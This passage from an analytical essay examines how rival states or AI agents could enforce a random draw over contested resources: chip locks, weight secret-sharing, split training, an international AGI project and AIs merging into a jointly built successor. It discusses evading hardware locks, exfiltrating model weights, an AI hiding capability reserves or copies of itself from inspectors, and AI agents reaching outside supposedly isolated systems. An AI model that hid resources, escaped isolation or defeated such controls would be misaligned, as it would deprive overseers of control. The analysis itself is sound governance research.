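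If the winner's chips let it grow from 50 units to 90, the loser would no longer gain by fighting. The loser therefore has the strongest reason to attack just after the draw, before the winner has grown much.

### Who controls the licences

Petrie and colleagues consider licences that any one of several states could sign, and licences that need the signatures of all of them or of a majority. If one signature is enough, no enemy can shut down a country's chips on its own, but after a draw the loser's government would keep its own chips running by signing licences for them. If every state must sign, the loser could switch off the winner's chips by withholding its signature. The winner's licence in the example is therefore permanent and comes from the device, which the two states could then destroy.

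Software updates raise the same problem. The guarantee processor's software will have faults, and if repairing them needs the loser's signature, the loser has a veto over the winner's chips every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests letting some fraction of the states extend the life of the existing version when they cannot agree on a new one. If a single state could do this, the loser might secretly extend the version that was in force before the draw and run its chips on that. If a majority must agree, two rivals need outside states to make up the majority, and in a group of three, any two could use their majority to extort the third. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that no state can secretly approve two versions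 at once. They leave the details to further research.

A more serious danger is that a state could find a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuse to sign the next update. Everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only report how their owners use them would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce rules. If one side cheats on a reporting agreement, the others can go back to unrestricted work the same day. A draw can't rely on reporting alone, because reports would not stop the loser.

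Both sides also have to trust whoever made the lock. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to earn that trust:

- Experts from all sides could examine an existing design or produce a new one together, justifying each choice.
- Each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only if the two processors agreed.
- Each bloc could build the casings for the other's chips, since it wants those to be strong. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licence check could let one bloc shut down the other's chips.

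Inspectors would have to watch production as well. A saboteur might slip 1,000 doctored chips into a factory's output. If inspectors took apart one finished chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one doctored chip.

### Suspicion of a hidden switch

A lock on AI chips gives whoever controls it power over a rival that uses them, and governments already worry that such locks exist. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, to explain the risks of the H20, a chip made for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American experts who had said that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor or a kill switch, and argued that building one would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. A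 company cannot easily prove that its chips lack a hidden function while their design is secret. Under FlexHEG, the lock's design would be published, but a Chinese buyer would still need to know who holds the signing keys.

American lawmakers have moved towards requiring chips to report their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, as a response to smuggling. That July, the Financial Times reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China secretly in three months. In a common method of checking location, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

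The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that text, and President Trump had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicts that Trump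 will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending.

The act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. None of the provisions described in these accounts of the bill would let anyone switch a chip off. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said that companies renting out its chips abroad would have to use Nvidia's tracking software. Tracking alone took a scandal and a year and a half of lobbying to get this far, so a shutdown mechanism that rivals jointly control is probably a long way off.

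### Monitored sites instead of locks

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, have drafted a treaty that does not require new chips. It would gather AI chips at declared sites monitored by the home government and an international agency. It would cover any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. Owners would keep title to their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Smaller owners might have to move their machines to a bigger site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

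The drafters want to prevent dangerous training everywhere, so their treaty has no winner. The sites could still be used for a draw that picks one, with inspectors confirming that the loser had powered its machines down. But most of the loser's chips would be in its own country, like the centrifuges in Hall B at Natanz. Its government could send the inspectors home and have the machines running again within hours, although training a powerful model on them would take much longer. The drafters rely on force for such cases, since chips at declared sites are easier for the other parties to destroy.

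The rivals could instead put their chips in a third country and use them over the internet. After the draw, the host would disconnect the loser. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced Nvidia chips already rent time on them in data centres abroad, and The Standard reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for that reason. Unless the chips were also locked, the host could use them itself, as the commission in the Saar could use its stake. If they were locked, the host would have the machines but no licence, much as the European air bases have bombs but no codes. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to move most of its computing power abroad, so this arrangement would suit companies or smaller states better.

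### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineers could adapt existing seals, cameras and casings to data centres within one to three years. These would show that someone had tampered with a chip but would not disable it. Building the lock into new chips would take longer. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add it to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. In April 2025 they hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which would have meant relying on retrofitted parts. They think a research effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a version that works with the leading chips.

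They don't estimate when a casing might be able to withstand a determined state, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge are better placed to judge. They think states can probably defeat the best casings available today, at an unknown cost per chip. Researchers with physical access have already defeated some commercial secure hardware.

Whether an imperfect lock is still useful depends on how much work it takes to unlock each chip. If a laboratory needed a week per chip, 100 laboratories would need almost ten years to unlock 50,000, and by then the chips would be obsolete. If one discovery unlocked them all at once, the loser could be back to full strength before the winner noticed.

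The treaty's drafters accept similar figures for the locks. They cite a 2024 estimate that a good lock against states that would cheat in secret but fear getting caught would take two to five years, and that weaker versions could be ready in months. They saw little progress in the year or so afterward. They think engineers could fit locks to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

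So the two camps disagree more about what to do before the locks are ready than about how long the locks would take. The drafters would start with the sites, because intelligence agencies could find the largest data centres within days or weeks. Moving the smaller groups of chips would take longer. Petrie and colleagues also want inspections, but to support the locks.

### Computing power does not keep

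Gold keeps about the same value while it is locked up, but chips age, and any computing time that goes unused is lost for good. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a generation of chips stays useful for the most advanced work for only 2.7 to 3.9 years. If both sides switched off their chips for a year while they negotiated a draw, the chips would lose a quarter to more than a third of that useful life. They would stay useful longer if the world's computing power grew more slowly, because newer chips would take longer to displace them.

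Licences reduce this loss because the chips can keep running until the draw, whereas Nepal's rifles could not be used while they were in the container. But each side would then use its chips to train the best models it could before the draw, and would keep those models even if it lost. To prevent this, the rivals could agree on licences that blocked large training runs but let the chips run existing models, so that hospitals and businesses could keep using them.

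Even then, a draw would decide control only of the chips that existed at the time. Within about four years, newer chips would be doing the most advanced work, and the loser could buy or make them unless the agreement also covered future production.

### What the loser keeps

Some of the loser's chips would be outside the scheme from the start. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census could find most of the older chips without locks, because a few large companies own most of them, but a government could press its companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie would exempt the graphics chips in home computers, which people can also use for AI, as long as nobody collected large numbers of them. The treaty's drafters say inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure whether inspectors could find 1,000 chips, and say fewer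 than 100 would be very hard to find. A researcher told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 chips.

Locks work particularly well against a government that reports chips as lost and moves them to a secret data centre. Inspectors alone might not find those chips, but a locked chip stops working when its licence expires, wherever it is.

A state that can make chips has a slower way out, because it can resume making them without locks. Aarne and Petrie say the delay would give the other side time to react. No country currently has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and they suggest deliberately keeping it that way. American policy has partly worked in the other direction. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced of its chips that American rules allowed there. A lock on new American chips would therefore reach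 few of the chips that China buys from now on. The United States is also pressing its allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines.

Whether the loser would use these ways out depends on what it gets under the deal. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that both accept limits on AI and might restart the race. Let G be the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, x the chance that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both, r the chance that the first to break the agreement wins, and L the value of the agreement to the side that is thinking of breaking it. That side keeps the agreement if

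G(1 − x)r < L.

Aarne and Petrie set L at 1 because both powers keep their present positions under their agreement. With G at 1.5 and x at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as r is below 0.74, and they think quick detection could keep it below that. A draw would leave the two sides in unequal positions. If losing halves the agreement's value to the loser, r must stay below 0.37, and if the loser gets nothing, no value of r is low enough. A loser might be more willing to abide by the result if the winner had to share some of what its AI produced. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule on the chips that would block a new model until its developer had given rivals access to it, but they note that this would be hard to build without a trusted third party acting like "an escrow provider".

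The loser can also ruin its own chips by breaking the casings, and it has little to lose by doing so once they are switched off. An agreement that the winner will collect the loser's machines would therefore work only if the machines were already somewhere the loser could not reach.

Locking the loser's chips does not protect the winner's chips from attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that states can already stop a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and treats it as a deterrent. After a draw, the loser could use the same sabotage to cancel the result. In the example, a loser that destroyed the winner's chips would have 30 units against 30 and could demand a new draw. The loser's formula does not include this gain.

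Both schemes would also help an attacker find targets. FlexHEG would need a register of data centres and chips, and the draft treaty would gather the chips at declared addresses. Iran makes this complaint about the inspectors who knew where its uranium was. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals' power to withhold each other's licences could replace the threat of bombing, since a state that was falling behind could use it to slow the leader. But the loser of the draw could also use that power to switch off the winner's chips, so the rivals would have to choose between this protection and the draw.

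The loser's engineers keep their knowledge when the chips are locked, but they need computing power to use it. The models they have already trained are a bigger problem, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If the loser copied a model's weights to ordinary chips before the draw, it could keep using and adapting the model. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that chips encrypt the weights of powerful models so that only approved chips can read them. This lock would have to be close to perfect. Training a forbidden model in secret would take many compromised chips, but according to Aarne and Petrie a single one might be enough to get a finished model out, and anyone who has the whole model can copy it. Such theft would be impossible if no single party ever had all the weights.

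## Model weights: splitting a model so that nobody holds all of it

An AI model is a file, so an owner who deposits it can keep a copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. In Nepal, the monitors could not tell whether the Maoists had hidden other rifles, but fighters could not use the rifles stored in the containers. Depositing a model does not stop its owner from using another copy, and the owner cannot prove that it has deleted every other copy.

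Unlike a copied blockchain coin, which can't be spent, a copied model works for anyone with the chips to run it, unless those chips encrypt the weights. Escrow can therefore work only for a model that no party has ever held in full.

### Dividing a secret

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people. His method, secret sharing, gives each person a number called a share and sets how many shares it takes to recover the secret. Suppose two rival states have encrypted a model and the key is 5 (a real key has dozens of digits). They want any two of three parties, the two states and a neutral holder, to be able to recover the key.

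1. They pick a random number, say 3.
2. They start at 5 and add 3 once, twice and three times, counting on a clock face where 0 follows 10. This gives 8, 0 and 3.
3. The first state gets the 8, the second state the 0 and the holder the 3. Everyone deletes the key and the random number.

The two states recover the key by comparing shares. Going from 8 to 0 takes three steps on the clock, so the random number was 3, and three steps back from 8 gives the key, 5. The holder can also recover the key with either state. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because the first state's 8 could come from a key of 5 and a random number of 3, a key of 6 and a random number of 2, and so on for every number on the clock.

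This arrangement suits a draw. Once a winner is drawn, the holder gives the winner its share, so the winner has two, and the loser cannot prevent it. The holder can't use the model alone, but it could still help one state cheat by handing over its share before the draw.

Whoever chose the 5 might remember it. The three parties can avoid this if each runs the procedure with its own secret and then adds up the shares it has received. The totals are shares of a new key, the sum of the three secrets, which nobody has seen. But secret sharing protects a model only while it is in storage, because someone had to have the readable model to encrypt it, and someone will have it whole again when it runs.

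### Training a model in pieces

Computers can calculate directly on encrypted data, but in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues judge that such cryptographic methods need far too much computation for large models. They work at Pluralis Research, which wants people who do not trust one another to train models on pooled computers. Few will contribute without a share of the revenue, and there will be little revenue if any contributor can copy the model and sell access to it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) had already proposed paying contributors in credentials for using the model. These credentials are worth something only if the model cannot leave the network.

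A language model is a chain of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. In the Pluralis design, each participant runs a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and never sees the other stages. Several participants run copies of the same stage, so the work continues if one drops out. The code and the training data can be public.

A participant could still leave and rejoin under new names until it had saved every stage. To make such a collection useless, participants holding neighbouring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if one stage ends by multiplying by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 5, together they multiply by 30. The two participants pick a random number, say 2, and the first doubles its weight to 12 while the second halves its weight to 2.5, which still makes 30. Next time they pick 3, and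 the weights become 36 and about 0.83. Someone who saved the 6 early and the 0.83 late has a pair that multiplies by about 5 instead of 30.

In a real model, the random number is a large table of numbers, 2,048 by 2,048 in one model tested, and both neighbours delete it after use. Most language models also have shortcuts that carry data past some layers. The shortcuts tie each stage's weights to the changes on both sides of it, so a collection of pieces fits together only if they all come from within three consecutive periods. New participants must wait two periods before getting a stage.

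Long and colleagues tested the changes on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 changes at 32-bit precision, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had moved by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Making the changes to a more precise copy kept on disk solved this.

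Running the Llama model with a change every 30 seconds took about 3 per cent longer, sent 0.1 per cent more data and needed 10 per cent more memory on the chip. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older model, the changes added 1.6 per cent to the time and less than 1 per cent to the memory, and the results were as good as without them. Training this way requires a compatible algorithm, which rules out the widely used AdamW.

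The experiment ran entirely on single machines that simulated a network, so the delays between real participants could be much longer. It did not cover attacks that exploit the timing or memory use of a participant's computer. Petals, an earlier system that runs models across volunteers' computers, generates about six tokens (word fragments) a second on a model with 70 billion weights, which is enough for one person's conversation but very little for a business or an army.

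### The cost of rebuilding

A participant who has saved mismatched pieces can try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues measure the protection by an excludability ratio,

E = (computing needed to build an equivalent model from what the participant has) ÷ (computing needed to train the model from scratch).

If E is 0, the participant can leave with the model, and if E is 1, taking part gave the participant no advantage over training alone. In a draw, the ratio measures how much of the work the loser would have to repeat, which is one part of its residual capacity.

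To estimate E, the team changed the layers of the Llama model in different ways and joined the mismatched layers together. Perplexity rose above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Retraining the joined model to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. This figure is for the best repair the team tried, and a better method would lower it.

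 Long and colleagues tested one small model, and they define the ratio on the assumption that nobody has a better attack.

They add that even a ratio of 0.1 would probably stop individuals and small groups, since a tenth of the cost of a large model is still an enormous amount of computing. A rival state is in a different position. If the joint training run took T months and the loser supplied a share f of the chips, it can rebuild the model alone in

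E × T ÷ f

months. Take the two states with 50,000 chips each and suppose they train together for three months, so that f is 0.5. With E at 0.6 the loser needs 3.6 months, and with E at 0.1 it needs 18 days. Even a perfect split (E = 1) gives the winner only six months, because the loser has the code, the data and the know-how, and nothing has happened to its chips.

### Two equal rivals

The design also assumes that any attacker, or group of attackers, controls only a small share of the computing. Participants get their stages at random, so an attacker with a small share is very unlikely to receive every stage at about the same time. If a model has 20 stages with five machines running each, then by the paper's formula someone with 1 per cent of the machines has about one chance in 100 billion of collecting a matching set over a year, with changes every 30 seconds.

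A state with half the machines has about a 53 per cent chance of running every stage at the first allocation, and is almost certain to have done so within three periods. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the security of their method weakens if a large part of the network is dishonest, and each of two equal rivals would make up half of the network.

Since the rivals know each other, they could drop the random allocation. One state would always run the first ten stages and the other the last ten. Neither would ever have the whole model, but each would have a working half. Long and colleagues mention that a participant could keep such a part fixed and train only what is missing, but they don't measure how much computing this saves.

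The fixed division also gives the loser a veto. If neither state has the whole model, each lacks at least one stage, so the loser holds something the winner needs and can destroy it or refuse to hand it over. If the winner needs nothing from the loser, it already had the whole model before the draw. No division between two parties avoids this, so they need a third party.

With secret sharing, the third party could help without becoming dangerous itself. Each state would deposit an encrypted copy of its ten stages with a neutral holder and split the key between the holder and the rival state. After the draw, the holder would give the winner the loser's encrypted stages and the rest of the key. The holder could not read either half of the model on its own. But a state might deposit a faulty copy, so before the draw the three would have to test the deposited copies by running the model from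 them without reassembling it.

Splitting a model also creates safety problems. Long and colleagues warn that nobody can inspect the weights of a split model or disable it, which rules out some safety tests and could help people who want to run a harmful service. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together.

### A project with nine governments

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes both dividing the weights and sharing control of the machines in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He wants a group of mostly democratic countries to build it together, so that no single country controls what follows. He bases the project on Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites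 starting in the 1960s.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they help make advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

The project would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to off switches. MacAskill says openly that both measures are there in case the United States defects, for instance by seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The project has no draw, since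 the members are meant to keep owning the model together.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, names Shamir's method as one way to divide the weights. With nine founders, any six could unlock them. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but six other founders could unlock the weights without it, because unlocking depends on the number of shares, not votes. Requiring an American share every time would prevent this but give the United States a veto.

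The voting rules restrain the United States less than they seem to. With 52 per cent of the shares, it could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing the weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders have 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would have 67 per cent, just over two thirds. But 23 per cent of the shares are for later members, including companies, and companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of these and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It would then need only the agreement of two thirds of the founders, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits that condition.

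Several parties could still defect:

- The United States could seize the data centres on its soil while they were running the model. The chips there have to work with readable weights, so the divided key would no longer protect anything unless the chips had locks of their own.
- The companies that MacAskill wants to hire for the training, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would have the weights before anyone divided them.
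- Any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to cooperate, and could demand concessions in return.

Off switches would help against the first of these only if a signal could reach machines that American officials controlled. The note also does not specify whether one government could use a switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could halt the whole project. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder variant from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only that share, so a founder could weaken a defector but not stop it.

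If the model ran in pieces across borders, as Pluralis proposes, no country's data centres would ever have all the weights. But the Pluralis design assumes an attacker much smaller than a country with half of the project's computing, and traffic between continents would slow the model down.

MacAskill expects many of the proposal's details to be wrong and does not plan to develop it further. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what their developers intend.

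### How fast a withheld model loses its value

A model in escrow keeps its value as a stake only while others cannot get one as good. The best measure of this is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and another, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

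The lag is longer in hacking, the skill that would matter most to rival states. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 about equal to a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and to one from December 2025 overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October.

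So if two rivals put a leading model in escrow and took a month to arrange the draw, a quarter to a third of the winner's general advantage would be gone. Chips, by comparison, keep their value for years. A hidden model might keep its lead somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because other developers can't train on its answers as they can with a model on sale. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the real lag longer than the measured one.

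MacAskill's treaty would do little to slow developers trying to catch up, because it would require approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than 1 per cent of that limit. The project could lower the threshold, but it would then have to police many more developers.

How quickly outsiders catch up also limits how much protection is useful. In the example, the loser needed 3.6 months to rebuild the model from mismatched pieces, about as long as outsiders need to publish an equivalent one. Making the pieces harder to repair would gain the winner little, since the loser could download the open model instead. On the other hand, a loser who can expect an equal model within a few months has less reason to start a war over this one.

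This reassurance fails if a lead of a few months is decisive, for example because the winner can use the model to build much better ones before anyone catches up. The loser then has a strong reason to act at once. The rivals could hold the draw before training starts, when there are no weights to copy or go out of date. The stake would then be the right to train the model, and enforcing the loser's promise not to train one would depend on the locks on its chips.

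## The ability to act: transferring everything to a jointly built AI

Whatever the stake, the loser has so far kept something to fight with, such as soldiers who remember their commanders, engineers who know how to build a centrifuge, or a copy of a model. Two rival AI agents might be able to give up even that by building a new AI together, transferring everything they have to it, and shutting down. The new AI would hold both sides' resources as well as the thing in dispute, and no loser would be left to break the deal.

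In *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) arrived at the idea by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to monitor managers who may run the company for their own benefit.

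Dai thought that two AIs could merge without continued monitoring. They would jointly build a third AI and give it all their information and property. Its utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is, would be a weighted average of theirs. The two would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai considered this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single one.

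### Building it under both sides' eyes

In online discussions the following year, Dai turned the idea into a procedure. He adapted a proposal by Tim Freeman in which an AI proves to another what code it runs by letting a new machine, which both watch being built, replace it. In Dai's version, the same machine replaces both AIs.

1. The two AIs bargain until they agree on a program for making decisions.
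2. They build a machine that runs this program, and each monitors the construction.
3. Each transfers its resources to the machine.
4. Both shut down.

The third step is the dangerous one, because after one AI transfers everything, its rival could keep what it has. Agreeing to transfer at the same moment doesn't help much, since either can hesitate.

Dai's safeguard is to program the machine so that neither AI can lose by transferring. If only one AI transfers, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted. It carries out the joint plan only if both transfer. In the example of the two equal agents and their data centre, suppose A transfers and B does not. The machine then has A's resources and A's aims, so it can expect the same 0.4 from a fight that A could. B can also expect only 0.4, instead of the 0.5 that a fair draw would have given it, so it has no reason to hold back. Acting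 as A would have is the machine's equivalent of an escrow agent returning A's deposit when a deal falls through.

For this to work, the machine must contain A's plans. But B has inspected the machine, so B could study how A would fight and then refuse to transfer. The builders could instead let A add its plans in encrypted form, with a rule, readable by both, that unlocks them only if B fails to transfer. B would then have to check the rule but not the plans.

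The safeguard also assumes that A is as strong inside the machine as it was outside. One participant in the discussions assumed that privileges and obligations involving outsiders would pass to the new machine. That may be true of a bank account, but it is less likely to be true of allies or soldiers, who might not take orders from a machine they had never dealt with.

### Handing over the right to play

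Another participant asked Dai for a model simple enough to program. Dai described an imaginary construction service to which each player submits a program. The service builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player can then transfer its resources to its machine, which makes all of that player's moves from then on. The machines play the game, along with any players who kept their resources.

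Dai's game was the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players, A and B, each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. With the service, both can submit a program that cooperates if everyone has transferred and defects otherwise. If A transfers but B keeps its resources, the machine defects on A's behalf and B gets at most 1. If B also transfers, it gets 3. Each player therefore does best by transferring if it expects the other to do so.

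Game theorists had already studied a similar device called a mediator. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it as a reliable entity that can ask players for the right to play on their behalf, and that responds to their messages in a way fixed beforehand. Players are free to decline and play for themselves. They show that in many games, mediators can make good outcomes stable even when several players plan a deviation together. This would matter if more than two states or AIs were merging, because some of them might agree to leave as a group.

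A mediator can also coordinate the players' moves by drawing lots. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study mediators that differ in how much they know about the players' situation. The paper shows that a natural class of these mediators can achieve fair and efficient results that no group of players has reason to abandon.

A mediator's rules can also be learned instead of written by hand. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the agents it served. They rewarded it for increasing the agents' total benefit, subject to constraints that gave the agents a reason to use it. They tested it only in simple one-off and repeated games played for points. Rivals about to hand over everything would probably prefer rules they could read to behaviour learned in training.

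Some random draws need only a mediator that gives advice. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two firms whose negotiating agents must use the same format, either ordinary language or structured messages. Each firm gets 5 if both use the format it prefers and 3 if both use the other one. If the formats differ, both lose 2. When the firms choose independently and neither gives way, they may settle into random choices that give each an average of only about 0.9. A mediator who tosses a fair coin and recommends the same format to both raises this average to 4. The firm that loses the toss still follows the advice, because it gets 3 by complying and would lose 2 by refusing.

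By contrast, the loser of a draw for the data centre gets nothing by complying, while a fight at even odds is worth 0.35 to it. Advice is not enough to make it comply, so the mediator must already have the loser's right to play.

The game theorists' models assume that the mediator is reliable and that a player who has handed over the right to play cannot also play. Dai proposes joint construction as a way to make a reliable mediator. Whether an AI could secretly keep playing after the handover is a separate problem.

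Dai wanted a joint machine to replace the courts that enforce agreements, while leaving the bargaining to the parties. Others in the 2009 discussions worked out that, between two players, such a machine could enforce any outcome, including a lottery, that gives each player on average at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. A player offered less would refuse, but one offered more would stay in if the machine would otherwise hold it down to that guaranteed minimum. If fighting guarantees each of the two equal agents 0.4, the machine could enforce a lottery at any odds between 40 to 60 and 60 to 40, and the agents would still have to agree on the odds.

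### Letting the successor make the draw

A machine that makes both players' moves can also toss the coin. An alternative raised in the 2009 discussions was for two AIs that had read each other's code to each pick a random number, with the sum deciding the outcome. Dai pointed out that whichever AI picked second could choose the number that suited it, unless the AIs hid their choices cryptographically, as Alice and Bob do in the blockchain lottery. A single machine that both players have inspected needs no exchange of messages, so neither player can cheat by quitting halfway through one.

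The builders would have to write the draw into the machine, because the weighted average that Dai first proposed would not produce one. Suppose the goals of the two unequal agents, one of which would win a fight seven times in ten, are weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The successor scores 0.7 if the data centre serves the stronger agent's goals and 0.3 if it serves the weaker one's, so it would choose the stronger agent every time, not seven times in ten. The weaker agent would refuse to merge, because it would get nothing from the merger and a fight is worth 0.24 to it. Dai later replaced the weighted average with cooperative game theory, which studies how partners can share the gains from binding agreements, because it ensures that each AI has enough reason to merge.

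Often the successor would not need a draw. If it held the data centre's administrator rights, it could divide the computing time 70 to 30, and neither agent could lock the other out. A draw would still be useful when two goals are incompatible, for example if one side wants to preserve a site and the other wants to build on it.

The successor might also solve the problem of disagreement about the odds, which ordinary escrow leaves open. Suppose again that each agent puts its own chance of winning a fight at 0.7. They could agree that the successor will examine both sides' weapons and secret plans, set the odds to match, and hold the draw at once. Each agent would expect the examination to confirm its own estimate, so each would value the deal at 0.7 and prefer it to fighting. As with the vote in the Saar, the disagreement would make the deal easier to reach.

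This would also help an AI with a secret advantage, which deserves better odds but would lose the advantage by revealing it to its rival. The machine could take the secret into account without passing it on. However, a side could fake some of its strength for the examination. Odds based on strength would also reward whichever side armed itself before the merger. One reply in later discussions was that capable AIs would foresee the arms race and merge before it started, at the odds it would have led to. To do that, they would have to agree on how the race would have ended.

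### What an AI could hold back

The fallback protects an AI whose rival openly refuses to transfer its resources, but it does not detect a rival that transfers most of them and hides the rest.

Suppose each side has 100 units of capability. B transfers all of its units, A hides h units and transfers the others, and A then loses the draw. The successor now works for B's goals with 200 − h units. If A's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total, then q is h/200. A has no collateral at risk, so it abides by the result only if

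(h/200)(1 − d) ≤ k.

If d is 0.2 and k is 0.05, as before, h can be at most 12.5, so inspectors would have to be able to find any reserve larger than an eighth of what A started with.

The builders could relax this requirement by promising something to the loser. If the successor devoted a tenth of the stake's value to the loser's goals for as long as the loser did not attack, the limit on h would rise to 37.5. The winner would get less, but both sides could accept much less thorough inspections.

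Without a penalty, each side has a reason to hide something. A hidden reserve may help its owner if they lose the draw, and it doesn't hurt them if they win, because the successor then serves their goals anyway. A reserve of 30 units makes a fight worth 0.07 to the loser, which raises the deal's value to A from 0.5 to 0.535.

A further rule could make a side caught hiding resources lose the draw automatically. If inspectors have more than about a 7.5 per cent chance of finding the 30 units beforehand, A does better by being honest. For a reserve of 50 units, the chance must exceed about 18 per cent, though a larger reserve should also be easier to find. However, the rule would also let either side win by planting a reserve and blaming its rival.

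Inspectors could hardly rule out that an AI had hidden a copy of itself, so they would do better to look for the chips the copy would need. Even that might not be enough, because a copy with no chips of its own might manage to use someone else's. In 2026, AI agents that their developers believed to be isolated reached outside systems.

The limit of 12.5 units applies only to a reserve that could win back the stake. A small stock of biological weapons would be a small share of total capability but could be enough to reopen the bargaining.

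### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, describes a joint successor in some detail. They stress that it is a guess about how AI might develop over the following years and that they hope it does not come true. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each come to depend on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. By 2029 both have built up dangerous new weapons.

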